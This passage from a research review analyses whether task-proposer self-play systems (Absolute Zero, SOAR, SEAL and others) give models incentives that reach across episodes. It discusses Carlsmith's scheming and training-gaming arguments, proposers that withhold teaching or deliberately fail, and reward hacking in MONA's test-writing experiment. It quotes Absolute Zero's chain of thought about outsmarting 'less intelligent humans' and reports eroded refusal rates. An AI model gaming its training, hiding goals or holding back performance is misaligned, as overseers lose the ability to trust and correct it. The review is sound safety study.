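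Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until Agent 1 starts to defect. Selection acts after every round, and there is no inner loop:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Copying after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | A defector replaces Agent 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A defector replaces Agent 1 |
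| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces Agent 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces Agent 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator replaces Agent 2 |

They describe only the first two rounds and say that the cycle then repeats. The later rows, which follow from their payoffs, suggest that defection dies out instead. A new defector does well for one round because it still benefits from its own past cooperation, and then it falls behind.

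Larger populations are more likely to include a strongly cooperative agent for selection to copy. The starting policies are random, and by the paper's formula about 1.4% of agents begin with at least a 90% chance of cooperating. That is about 14 agents in a population of 1,000, but usually none in a population of 10. Short intervals between selection steps help because they give the policy gradient less time to turn those agents into defectors.

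An outer loop can also reward cooperation by summing rewards over a longer period, which gives an early choice credit for the reward it causes later. To test this separately, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient that maximised the total reward over the last T rounds. The agents now cooperated only when T was greater than 1. An agent that cooperates throughout the interval loses half a point in each of the T rounds and gains a point in T − 1 of them, a net effect of T/2 − 1. This is −1/2 for one round, zero for two and 4 for ten.

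Researchers can act as an outer loop, as training programs do. Carlsmith points out that they select among learners when they try many learning algorithms and keep the ones that work best, though he considers this pressure weak enough to ignore next to gradient descent.

### Cooperation without an outer loop

Q-learning can produce cooperation without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues used a version that keeps an average of the rewards each action has earned, called the action's Q-value. The agent usually takes the action with the higher average, but 10% of the time it picks at random. The discount factor is again zero.

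If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the average payoff would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent with a habit usually repeats its previous action. While it mostly cooperates, cooperating usually earns 0. If it switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 in each round after that, so the average for defecting soon falls and the agent goes back to cooperating.

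Ten of 30 agents settled into this pattern. Three of the first five runs showed it, and in those the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Both Q-values stayed near −0.07, which fits the explanation. An average of −0.07 means about 7% of cooperations followed a defection and about 43% of defections followed a cooperation. For the switches in each direction to balance, the agent must cooperate in about 86% of rounds.

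The other 20 agents learned to defect, with Q-values of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Krueger and colleagues had given each agent one artificial memory of losing half a point by defecting, and began the game as if the agent had just cooperated. Without this favourable start, every agent defected. Once established, though, cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 rounds.

A discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee that an algorithm ignores later episodes. With this setting, Q-learning credits each reward only to the current action, even if an earlier choice caused it. But if the agent usually repeats the same action, the average reward for that action includes the effects of having taken it before.

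### A recommender that changes its readers

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a reader would click, and the site used these predictions to choose the top article. Showing a reader an article type increased that reader type's interest in it. Readers also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them. Auto-induced shift would therefore occur under any training method, and the experiment tested whether an outer loop would increase it.

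Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without population-based training, and repeated this 20 times. Population-based training, which applied selection every ten steps, made the recommenders learn faster and reach higher accuracy. It also changed readers' interests faster and further, and the mix of readers faster. Within a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader left.

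The team compared recommenders with the same accuracy, because a better recommender might change its readers more simply because it has learned more. Above 60% accuracy, selection was associated with more change in the readers, but at low accuracy it was associated with less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. This result is weaker evidence than the game provides, because no single choice shows a recommender giving up accuracy now to gain it later. The pattern also depended on starting with a nearly even mix of readers, and on that mix changing faster than the readers' interests.

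### Swapping environments

As a remedy, the team tried "context swapping", which moves learners between copies of the environment after every step. An agent that cooperates still loses half a point, but the point it creates goes to the next agent in that copy. If there are more agents than steps in an interval, no agent returns to a copy before selection. Under population-based training, cooperating then helps a rival and lowers the cooperator's own rank.

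In both unit tests, swapping brought the behaviour close to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped every Q-learning agent from settling into cooperation, because an agent's past behaviour no longer determined its starting state.

Swapping didn't work for the recommender. Under population-based training, it made no clear difference to how much readers changed, and without that training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit the recommender because the copies become different from one another. Each recommender keeps moving to a site with different readers, for whom the best predictions may differ.

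### From small agents to language models

A task proposer may be able to gain from a changed solver, but these results mean that training favours a task for its later benefits only if the algorithm credits the later reward to that task, or to the proposer's tendency to write such tasks. The algorithm can do this by summing rewards over a longer period, selecting among proposers, or using an average that mixes the effects of past and present choices.

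No replication of the test appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, and there appears to be no version with a language model. The closest work is *MONA* (2025), in which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues studied credit between the steps of a single episode. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how thorough they were.

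Ordinary reinforcement learning gave the test-writing step credit for the later reward too. Over ten runs, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward rose, but its code did poorly on better, hidden tests. The paper's method, MONA, trains each step only on its own reward, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. With MONA, the model scored lower on the measured reward but much better on the hidden tests.

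Farquhar and colleagues also found that the problem could return if the overseer's judgement depended on the actual outcome, since that outcome then affected the reward for the earlier step. Their experiment supports the same explanation as the game, in a much larger model. But the model's weights don't change between writing the tests and writing the code, whereas a proposer's later episodes may involve a solver that has trained in the meantime.

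Other researchers create cross-episode incentives on purpose. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains a language model over several attempts at a task, so it learns to solve the task by trial and error. In Minesweeper, this produced more varied attempts and more successes than training on single episodes. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also trains across episodes, keeping the transcripts of earlier ones in the model's context while the environment resets. In Krueger's test, by contrast, the designers want each round to be separate.

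In the online post *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, one of the original researchers proposed running that test on language models but reported no results. Results from explaining the game in a prompt would be hard to interpret, because the test was designed for learning algorithms, not finished models. The researcher preferred to fine-tune a model on the game with no weight on later rewards, and would treat cooperation afterwards as fairly strong evidence that the model was malign. A commenter objected that the model might only be imitating far-sighted people or characters. The suggested remedy was to use material far from the training data, such as an invented language.

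Another reason for caution is that a model could keep cooperating through a long period of fine-tuning just because it began that way. Under the policy-gradient formula, a model that starts out cooperating 99.9% of the time gets an average push towards defection about 250 times weaker than one that cooperates half the time, because it rarely tries defecting.

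## How far ahead each proposer is paid to look

Training favours a task for its later benefits only if the task changes something that later rewards depend on and the algorithm credits those rewards to the task. Most task proposers meet the first condition, since the solver keeps what it learns, but very few meet the second.

### The cases compared

In this table, a round is one choice of tasks, the solver's training on them, and the reward for choosing them. The training and the reward can come in either order.

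| System | What the reward is computed from | Solver updates before the reward | Weights of proposer and solver | Is the updated solver kept? | Does a task get credit for later rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | Bob's steps minus Alice's | 0 | Separate | Yes | No |
| PAIRED | The antagonist's score minus the protagonist's | 0 | Separate | Yes | No |
| Absolute Zero | The current pass rate | 0 | Shared | Yes | No |
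| R-Zero | Agreement among the current solver's answers | 0 | Separate | Yes | No |
| Graves and colleagues | The fall in loss | 1 | Separate | Yes | No |
| Matiisen and colleagues, addition | The change in score | 10 | Separate | Yes | No |
| *Learning to Teach* | How soon the student reaches a target accuracy | Up to a whole run | Separate | Until the run ends | Yes, until the run ends |
| SEAL | A test of the trained copy | A whole fine-tuning run | Shared | No | No |
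| SOAR | The gain on hard problems | 10 to 20 | Separate | Only after a promotion | No |

In the first four rows, the reward depends on the current solver. In the other five, the solver trains before the reward is calculated, so the proposer can earn more by improving the solver. The amount of training varies widely. For each passage, Zweiger and colleagues go through the training text ten times, one line per update, so a 15-line self-edit plus the passage takes about 160 updates. SOAR's students train for ten updates at first and slightly longer after each promotion.

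Sundaram and colleagues divide the field in a similar way, by whether the reward measures real improvement. They class Absolute Zero, R-Zero and several other recent systems as using intrinsic or proxy rewards, and name SEAL as an exception. The same division also separates proposers that earn reward by changing the solver from those that don't.

The teacher in *Learning to Teach* is the only proposer whose early choices both change the student it goes on to teach and get credit for the result at the end of the run. SEAL discards the trained copy, so a self-edit can affect later rounds only through the outer update. In the remaining systems, a task can change the solver that the proposer faces next, but the algorithm doesn't credit the task for its later effects.

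Two of the papers describe a longer horizon but don't train for it. Matiisen and colleagues define the teacher's episode as the student's whole training run, but they use bandits that credit one choice at a time. Zweiger and colleagues point out that a self-edit's reward depends on the model's current weights, so the full state includes those weights, which the model can't read. Each outer update changes the weights, but their objective includes only the reward for the current self-edit.

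Saving computation is a good reason to keep the horizon short. On handwritten digits, the teacher in *Learning to Teach* got one reward per full run and needed 50 runs to learn. If the same were true of SOAR's teacher, its training would take roughly 77,000 to 96,000 GPU-hours.

### How baselines remove the effect of earlier rounds

Carlsmith wondered whether starting on a good day might strengthen an agent's habits, because the agent gets more reward than expected whatever it does. Several proposers avoid this because their baselines come from the same round.

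Neither SOAR nor Absolute Zero credits earlier proposals for raising the rewards of later ones. In SOAR, all four question sets in a step start from the same student, and each set's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. If earlier questions had made this student easier to teach, so that every set earned 0.01 more, that average would also rise by 0.01 and every advantage would stay the same. Absolute Zero subtracts the average reward of proposals of the same type in the same step. If the solver had become so weak that every proposal earned 0.2 more, that average would rise by 0.2 too. A change that helped some proposals more than others would affect which ones training strengthens, but the earlier proposals that caused it still wouldn't be credited.

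For each of Alice's actions, the update adds up the rewards from that action to the end of the current game. Sukhbaatar and colleagues then subtract a baseline, which is the reward that a network trained on earlier games predicts from the current state. If Bob suddenly got worse, Alice's rewards would exceed the predictions until the network adjusted, and training would reinforce much of what Alice did in the meantime. This could add noise, but it wouldn't single out the tasks that had made Bob worse.

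SEAL's puzzle experiment had no baseline, but it had only one round of reinforcement learning, so a self-edit had no later round to affect.

Bandits are more exposed, because they compare averages collected over many rounds. Krueger's Q-learning agents sometimes settled into cooperation this way, even with no weight on later rewards, though most did not, even with a favourable start. As an illustration that rescales Krueger's payoffs, suppose a teacher can set a basic lesson, which gains 0.1 now and adds 0.2 to the gain from the next lesson, or a drill, which gains 0.2 now and adds nothing. A teacher that usually sets the basic lesson gains 0.3 from each one. If it switches to drills, the first gains 0.4 and each later one only 0.2, so the average for drills may soon fall below 0.3 and the teacher may switch back. A bandit teacher could therefore learn to set a lesson for its later benefits,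 although each reward formally counts only for the present choice.

### A longer horizon under a pass-rate reward

None of these papers works out what its proposer would do if later rewards also counted. That depends on the kind of reward, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a proposer has Absolute Zero's reward of 1 minus the pass rate, and can set one of two tasks. The solver's pass rate on the first task is 0.3, so setting it gives a reward of 0.7. Training on it teaches the solver a skill that helps with every task the proposer can write. The pass rate on those tasks rises to 0.6, so the best reward available in the next round is 0.4. The second task has a pass rate of 0.4 and gives a reward of 0.6. Training on it teaches the solver nothing, so the proposer can still get 0.7 in the next round by setting the first task.

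| First task | Reward now | Best reward next round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches the skill | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Teaches nothing | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

If each reward counts only for its own task, training favours teaching, by 0.7 to 0.6. If both rounds count, it favours not teaching, by 1.3 to 1.1. With a discount factor γ on the second reward, the totals are

teaching: 0.7 + 0.4γ

not teaching: 0.6 + 0.7γ

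Proposing the useless task instead of teaching the lesson lowers the proposer's current reward by 0.1 and raises its next reward by 0.3, so it earns more discounted reward when γ is greater than 1/3. Cooperating in Krueger's game involves a similar trade-off.

The example depends on how much a lesson reduces what the proposer can earn next. Call the best reward after teaching x. Over both rounds, teaching comes out ahead if

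0.7 + x > 1.3

or x > 0.6. A proposer that could always write a suitably harder task would still earn 0.7 after teaching, and a longer horizon would give it no reason to hold back. A task that the solver can never learn, such as predicting a coin toss, would also change the result. If it earned 0.6 in every round whatever else the solver knew, the proposer would get 1.3 in total whether it taught the skill first or second.

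Alice is in the worst position, because it can no longer earn a reward from any task once Bob has learned the shortest route between every pair of states. Bob does learn this in the equilibrium that Sukhbaatar and colleagues describe. An Alice trained to maximise its total reward over many games would therefore do better to delay that point for as long as possible.

Absolute Zero has no such fixed limit, since programs can become arbitrarily complicated. Its proposer wrote harder tasks as training went on. The limit would be the proposer's own ability. If the solver improved faster than the proposer could find harder tasks, x would fall, and withholding would start to increase the proposer's reward under a longer horizon.

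For R-Zero, designers would also have to decide which questions get the later rewards. After the challenger's own training has stopped, it writes 8,000 questions. The program filters them, and the solver trains on the rest, but the challenger gets no reward for any of them. If its rewards from the next iteration were credited to these questions, the challenger would have an incentive to leave the solver giving inconsistent answers.

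### A longer horizon under a measured gain

Measured gains behave differently because they add up. Let Sₜ be the solver's skill after round t, and let the reward for that round be Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁. Over T rounds, the intermediate terms cancel:

(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (S_T − S_T₋₁) = S_T − S₀

Matiisen and colleagues use this cancellation to show that maximising the teacher's total reward means maximising the student's final scores. A longer horizon can change which lesson the teacher prefers, but it does so in favour of more learning:

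| First lesson | Gain now | Gain next round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortcut for one kind of problem | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| A more general method | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The teacher favors the shortcut when it gets credit for one round and the general method when it gets credit for two. It can't increase its total reward by holding the solver back, since a loss of 0.3 and a later recovery of 0.3 cancel out.

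Discounting later rewards doesn't change this. If training continues indefinitely and each round counts γ times as much as the one before, the total is

(1 − γ)(S₁ + γS₂ + γ²S₃ + …) − S₀

Apart from the starting skill, this reward is a weighted average of the solver's skill in all later rounds. A teacher would get a higher reward if the solver learned early and did not forget.

The argument requires that every round use the same test and that the reward count every change in score between tests. One of the two reward formulas that Matiisen and colleagues give can miss changes, because it compares the student's score on a task with its score the last time it practised that task. Suppose the student reaches 0.9 on three-digit addition, falls to 0.6 while practising other tasks, and never returns to three-digit addition. The teacher's total reward includes the gain but not the loss. The other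 formula, for mixed batches, includes such losses because the student is tested on every task after every step.

Taking absolute values stops gains and losses from cancelling, because the teacher is then rewarded both when the solver forgets and when it relearns. A solver whose score alternated between 0.6 and 0.9 each round would earn its teacher 30 points over 100 rounds, while one whose score rose steadily from 0 to 1 and stayed there would earn only 1 point.

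Graves and colleagues rescale their rewards, which also means the rewards no longer add up to the student's total gain. Their program finds the 20th and 80th percentiles of past gains, sets any gain below the lower value to −1 and any gain above the upper value to 1, and scales the rest linearly between them. Suppose the percentiles stayed at 0 and 0.02. A loss of 0.20 would score −1, and ten gains of 0.02 would score 10. The student would end where it began, but the teacher would have 9 points. Prediction gain has another problem over a long horizon. Each new batch of coin tosses would show a small gain, and the program would never record the student losing it on the next batch.

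These rewards don't cause that problem as long as the teacher gets credit for only one round, because a bandit that credits one choice at a time can't learn to produce a loss followed by a recovery. The rescaling helps the bandit adjust as gains shrink with the student's learning.

SEAL's general formula gives a self-edit a reward of 1 for any improvement and 0 otherwise. Suppose the program kept each trained copy and credited earlier self-edits with later rewards. An improvement of 0.3 would then earn 10 points if it came in ten small steps but only 1 point if it came in a single step, and forgetting would not be penalized. For passages, though, Zweiger and colleagues rewarded the best of five self-edits for each passage. With 50 passages, every round has exactly 50 winners, however well the copies do. Counting later rewards would therefore add the same amount to every self-edit's reward,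 so none could earn more by affecting later rounds.

### SOAR's promotion rule

In SOAR, the rewarded gains don't add up to the student's final skill, because most steps restart from the same student. A set of questions that raises the student's score by 0.009 can receive a reward of 0.009 in one step and again in the next. The questions stop being rewarded only when a promotion makes the improvement permanent, which happens when the average reward over three steps exceeds 0.01.

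A teacher credited for the whole run could exploit the promotion threshold by staying below it. Two hypothetical teachers, each running for 200 steps, show how. The first receives a reward of 0.009 at every step, so it never reaches the threshold. The second finds better questions every 50 steps and each time receives 0.009, 0.011 and 0.012 over three successive steps. The average of about 0.0107 triggers a promotion, after which the second teacher receives nothing until it finds better questions again.

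| Teacher | Promotions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays below the threshold | 0 | 1.8 |
| Improves the student | 4 | 0.13 |

The first teacher would receive about 14 times as much reward, although its student would be unchanged at the end of the run. Raising the threshold to 0.015, which Sundaram and colleagues tried in a few runs, would make the reward available without a promotion 50% larger.

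SOAR's actual algorithm doesn't encourage the teacher to hold back. It compares each set of questions only with the other sets in the same step, so holding back immediately lowers a set's advantage. Promotion makes later rewards smaller, but the update doesn't penalize the questions that caused the promotion. In the published HARP run, the teacher's reward also rose steadily before each promotion, which doesn't look like holding back.

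Sundaram and colleagues trained some teachers without promotions. These teachers had the same student at every step, so they couldn't influence a later student.

Designers who wanted to reward SOAR's teacher over a whole run could remove the incentive to hold back by counting only permanent gains. At each promotion, the teacher would get a reward equal to the new student's improvement over the old one. If every test used the same hard problems, these rewards would add up to the final student's score minus the original student's score. But a run would produce at most a few rewards, since no published run had more than four promotions.

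### One model in both roles

When the same weights are used to propose and solve tasks, a proposal can affect later rounds even if the solver never trains on it. In Absolute Zero, the reward for a proposal adjusts the weights used to write and answer the next step's tasks, and the proposal may also appear as an example in a later prompt. Zhao and colleagues compute the reward before either effect occurs and apply it only to the proposal's text.

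Suppose the model starts giving meaningless names to the variables in the programs it proposes. Training might strengthen this habit because it makes the programs harder to follow. Since the proposer and solver share weights, the model might then use worse names in its own solutions to induction tasks and make more mistakes. Its later induction proposals would get higher rewards because the solver would fail more often. But training wouldn't strengthen the habit for raising those rewards, because they would be credited to the later proposals, and the baseline would remove any increase that those proposals all shared. Training the solver would also tend to weaken the habit, since it rewards correct answers.

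A proposer can therefore drift into behaviour that happens to raise its later rewards. To show that training had an incentive to produce this behaviour, one would have to show that the later rewards reinforced it. In Absolute Zero, the rewards at one step do not reinforce what the proposer did at earlier steps.

This protection depends partly on separating rewards between roles, as well as between steps. If the two roles' rewards were pooled, the model could gain within a single step by deliberately failing a task. Suppose it lowered its pass rate on a task from 0.5 to 0.4. The proposal's reward would rise by 0.1. A correct answer earns 1 and a well-formatted wrong one −0.5, so the average reward for answers would fall by 0.15, more than the proposal gained. But Zhao and colleagues divide rewards by their standard deviation, separately for each role. If the standard deviation were 0.25 for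 proposals and 0.75 for answers, the proposal would gain 0.4 and the answer would lose 0.2, so crediting answers with the proposal's reward would encourage deliberate failure.

SEAL has a similar structure. Its outer update changes both the model that will write the next self-edits and the model that will learn from them. When Cheong and colleagues trained a model to produce winning rewrites, its later rewrites got worse, and no reward penalized the earlier rewrites for this decline. Zweiger and colleagues leave out part of the gradient, which could have given the model an incentive to become easier to train.

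When the proposer and solver have separate weights, updating the proposer doesn't directly change the solver. Each update still changes the proposer's own later proposals, as it does for SOAR's teacher at every step. SOAR's algorithm, too, gives a question no credit for improving the teacher's later questions.

### Selection among runs and designs

Researchers also exert selection pressure when they choose among runs and designs, though Carlsmith considers it weak. They choose based on results at the end of training, so they can favour an effect that takes many rounds to appear.

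Sundaram and colleagues' preliminary experiments show roughly how strong this pressure is. They tried four learning rates for the teacher, four sizes of question set, three promotion thresholds and two lengths of moving average, which makes at most 96 combinations. Choosing one of 96 options conveys less than 7 bits of information, whereas a single run tests 800 question sets containing 51,200 questions. Each new teacher also started from the original model's weights, so it couldn't inherit a habit that an earlier teacher had learned. Population-based training is more powerful because it copies the trained weights.

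The kind of proposer that designers favour depends on what they select for. Sundaram and colleagues chose their settings by the student's performance on the hard training problems, and Zhao and colleagues judged Absolute Zero by the solver's benchmark scores. Selecting on either measure favours proposers that teach, so it works against the withholding that a longer horizon would encourage under a pass-rate reward.

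Selecting proposers by their own reward could favour one that holds back, since the proposer with the highest total might be the one whose solver had learned least. Sundaram and colleagues used the teacher's reward to choose the step at which to test their teachers. They picked step 200 for MATH and step 170 for HARP, based on where rewards levelled off in early runs. This is very unlikely to have favoured a teacher that held back, because they used the same step for every teacher trained on a benchmark.

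SOAR's promotions are also a form of selection, but they act on students, and SOAR never replaces the teacher with a copy of a more successful one. If a team trained many pass-rate proposers in parallel, each with its own solver, and repeatedly copied the ones with the highest rewards, it would recreate the outer loop in Krueger's experiment. Proposers that had not taught their solvers could then have an advantage, even if every gradient update within a run favoured teaching.

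## Whether such training could produce goals that outlast the episode

A proposer could come to care about what happens in later rounds even if training never rewards it for those outcomes. Carlsmith studies such beyond-episode goals because a model with one might behave well in training to protect the goal, then act on it afterwards. This possibility matters most for proposers rewarded for a solver's measured gains, such as SOAR's teacher, because they earn their reward by changing another model.

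### Two origins of a long-term goal

Carlsmith describes two ways a beyond-episode goal could arise. They differ in the role of training-gaming, which means deliberately doing whatever training rewards.

In one, the goal appears for reasons unrelated to training-gaming and survives because pursuing it earns reward. A model trained to collect gold coins might come to want as many coins as possible over all time. As long as it doesn't know that other episodes exist, it behaves like a model that wants coins only in this one. Once it understands it is in training, it might keep collecting coins as its designers want, to keep training from changing its goal. Such a goal could also appear after the model understands its situation. For example, the aims of an AI scientist might drift towards understanding as much about the universe as possible.

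In the other, training creates the long-term goal because the goal leads to training-gaming. Suppose a model understands its training and has a short-term curiosity that lowers its reward. Training could weaken the curiosity or make it longer-term. A model that wanted to satisfy its curiosity for years to come would have a reason to get full reward now and avoid being modified.

Carlsmith is unsure that gradient descent could find this solution. Gradient descent makes tiny changes to the weights, each of which has to increase the reward, and a curiosity that lasts slightly longer may not lead to any training-gaming. He compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. Probably no tiny change to the man's brain would make him devote himself to the distant future instead. But Carlsmith doesn't rule out the solution, because intuitions about what small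 steps can achieve are unreliable, as they were for people who thought that eyes could not have evolved.

### Applying them to SOAR's teacher

A proposer that wants its solver to do well on the test after ten updates would write much the same questions as one that wants its solver to be good at maths permanently, so training would reward both. Carlsmith suspects that goals have no time limit by default. A model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may still care afterwards whether the problem gets solved.

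He also points out that a model may measure time in tokens or simulated steps rather than by the calendar, which he thinks makes a goal more likely to extend past the episode. Each step of a SOAR run lasts about 14 to 18 minutes, but the teacher sees only a prompt and its own response. Neither marks the end of the student's test, so a goal about the student would have no obvious end point.

Training rewards the two teachers differently when a lesson's benefits take longer to appear. A teacher that passes over a quick shortcut for the sake of later benefits gets a smaller reward, and SOAR would make its questions less likely. Carlsmith's main argument against beyond-episode goals is similarly that training applies no direct pressure to have them and penalises them whenever they reduce reward. For example, a model given five minutes to work on a maths problem would do badly in training if it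 spent them writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century.

Training may penalize a long-term goal only weakly if pursuing it lowers the reward only slightly. Suppose that sets of questions with lasting benefits receive 0.002 less reward on average than sets with quick benefits, and that chance moves each set's reward up or down by about 0.01. SOAR would need about 200 sets of each kind before the difference in average reward was twice the noise in that difference, and a full run has only 800 sets. Training would still work against the long-term goal on average, but it might not remove it.

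Designers can train against goals that outlast the episode by making them reduce the model's reward. Carlsmith suggests offering the coin collector a chance to give up coins now for more coins later, and training it to decline. Designers could similarly let a teacher choose between lessons that help the student now and lessons that help it later, and reward only the immediate gain. This training is more reliable before the model understands how it is being trained, because afterwards a model with a long-term goal might decline the trade to hide that goal.

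It is harder to see how training could give SOAR's teacher a long-term goal that works by motivating it to game its training. The teacher would have to understand that training can change it, but its prompt contains only a request for a maths problem, and it is never shown how the student did. A larger model might have learned enough about machine learning to guess that it is being trained, but the published teacher has only 3 billion parameters and receives about 200 updates.

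A long-term goal also needn't be dangerous. Carlsmith uses "scheming" only for models that game their training to gain power for themselves or other AIs. A model that wanted its developers to get pay rises might also try to maximize its reward if good results led to pay rises, but that would be much less worrying.

### Longer episodes and the skill of changing a model

Carlsmith thinks that training on longer episodes makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. The basic argument against such goals is just as strong, because training on month-long episodes still penalises a model that gives up reward within the month for something after it. But a model trained this way gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and understands them better. If a schemer needs many such habits as well as a long-term goal, training would have fewer of them left to instil. He also has a vaguer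 intuition, which he admits he can't justify, that a model trained to care about a whole month or year is more likely to care about the indefinite future.

Longer episodes can also cause problems even if the model has no goal beyond the episode. In a month-long episode, a model whose only goal was reward within that month would have an incentive to help take control of the reward process if doing so increased its reward before the month ended. A proposer rewarded for the student's measured gain would have a similar incentive to tamper with the student's test if it had access to it.

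A quarter of an hour is short by comparison, but in that time the teacher's questions change another model's weights. A proposer that could predict those changes could also predict something about its own training, especially if it began as a copy of the solver, as in SOAR and SEAL. That ability could help it protect a goal from training, which is a reason to worry more about measured-gain rewards than about rewards for solving maths problems.

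Current proposers show little sign of having learned to make such predictions. The policy gradient makes questions that earned reward more likely, so a teacher can improve by picking up good writing habits. Training mainly made SOAR's teacher more consistent, and it taught SEAL's model partly to write longer lists. Neither change requires predicting how training will change another model. Prediction would be more useful to a proposer that could use a solver's mistakes and the results of earlier lessons.

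Carlsmith also sees risks when designers try to create a long-term goal on purpose, by rewarding behaviour that looks likely to raise a company's later profits. The model might learn to please the assessors instead, or acquire a goal they can't distinguish from the intended one. For example, assessors might see that a plan is likely to make the company successful in three years, but miss that it will also cause a lot of harm.

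Absolute Zero's pass-rate reward is a similar assessment, because it scores tasks by their difficulty while its designers want the solver to learn. A proposer that cared about the solver's learning would avoid tasks of the right difficulty that teach nothing, and would lose the reward for them. Training therefore favours a proposer that aims for the right difficulty. Rewarding measured gain leaves less room for this substitution, because the reward depends on what the solver learned, at least up to the time of the test.

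### The "uh-oh moment"

The best-known warning sign from a task proposer comes from Absolute Zero. While training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Zhao and colleagues noticed several worrying chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In the one they printed, from step 132, the model plans an absurdly convoluted Python function whose output would be extremely hard to deduce. It writes that the aim is to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and that this is "for the brains behind the future".

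Much of this follows from the instructions. The prompt for deduction tasks calls for a program whose output takes deep reasoning to work out. It describes the task as an I.Q. test for a test subject and lists difficulty among the criteria for a good task. The reward is also higher for hard tasks. A proposer that aims to outsmart the solver is therefore pursuing something that earns reward within its own episode.

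The remark about less intelligent humans is stranger, because neither the prompt nor the reward calls for it. But a single passage can't show that the model held this attitude at other times or that it affected the tasks. It also can't show that self-play caused the remark. Testing that would require giving the same prompts to the original Llama model many times and comparing the results. Zhao and colleagues call for further investigation and conclude that systems like theirs still need oversight. They list managing self-improving systems safely as a problem they did not address.

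### Falling safety scores

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how safety changes in several kinds of self-improving system. They tested four of the models that Zhao and colleagues had released after Absolute Zero training, along with the corresponding base models. The first three columns of results show how often a model's response to a harmful request was judged safe. The last shows how often the coding models refused to write malicious software.

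| Starting model | HarmBench (%) | HEx-PHI (%) | SALAD-Bench (%) | RedCode-Gen refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

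All 14 scores fell, though some of the smaller drops could be partly chance. On HarmBench, which has 400 requests, the smaller general model gave 18 more unsafe responses. The drops of 6 to 9 points on SALAD-Bench are very unlikely to be chance, because it has about 21,300 requests. On RedCode-Gen, which has 160 requests, the smaller coding model went from 50 refusals to one.

Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero themselves for 200 steps on the two 7-billion-parameter models, testing them on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety tended to decline gradually throughout the run.

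The scores depend on how each benchmark defines safety. Language models judged the responses on all four. On HEx-PHI, the judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and anything below 5 counted as safe. A muddled answer to a harmful request could count as safe, so a model that became better at following instructions might score worse even if it refused just as often. This can't explain the drop on RedCode-Gen, where a response counted as a refusal only if the model clearly declined the request.

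A more likely explanation for the loss of refusals is that Absolute Zero never rewards declining a task. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is often shallow and easy to erode, and that repeated training towards a goal may lead a model to neglect safety constraints.

These before-and-after comparisons don't isolate the effect of self-play, because they don't show how each model would have changed after the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written programming problems. They also can't separate the effect of training the proposer from that of training the solver, because one model does both jobs. Shao and colleagues also found a decline in AgentGen, which generates planning tasks and trains a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on recorded attempts at them. The decline therefore doesn't seem to depend on Absolute Zero's proposer reward.

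An agent can refuse less often even without any change to its weights. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent solve software problems and write notes on strategies that worked. They then put the notes in its prompt and tested it on RedCode-Gen. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as references raised the rate to 66.9%.

Further training can also restore some of the lost safety. When the researchers gave Absolute Zero's smaller general model extra safety training, its safe rate rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, close to the original 64.0%. This is consistent with the model having partly forgotten how to refuse. It is weaker evidence against a hidden goal, because a model that understood its training might behave well to protect such a goal.

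None of these tests measures whether a model gives up reward now for something later, which is the behaviour that would distinguish a long-term goal. A model that answers every request will fail a safety benchmark whether its goals concern the distant future or only the current answer. Absolute Zero also rewards its proposer according to the solver's pass rate, so its scores are poor evidence about whether rewarding a proposer for changing the solver produces lasting goals.

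### Tasks that a solver is reluctant to do

A commenter in an online discussion of Absolute Zero suggested another way that self-play could make a model less safe. A solver might fail some tasks it could do because it finds them ethically distasteful. The proposer could then earn reward by writing more of these tasks, and the solver would learn to overcome its reluctance. The commenter feared that this would cause emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts to behave badly in unrelated situations.

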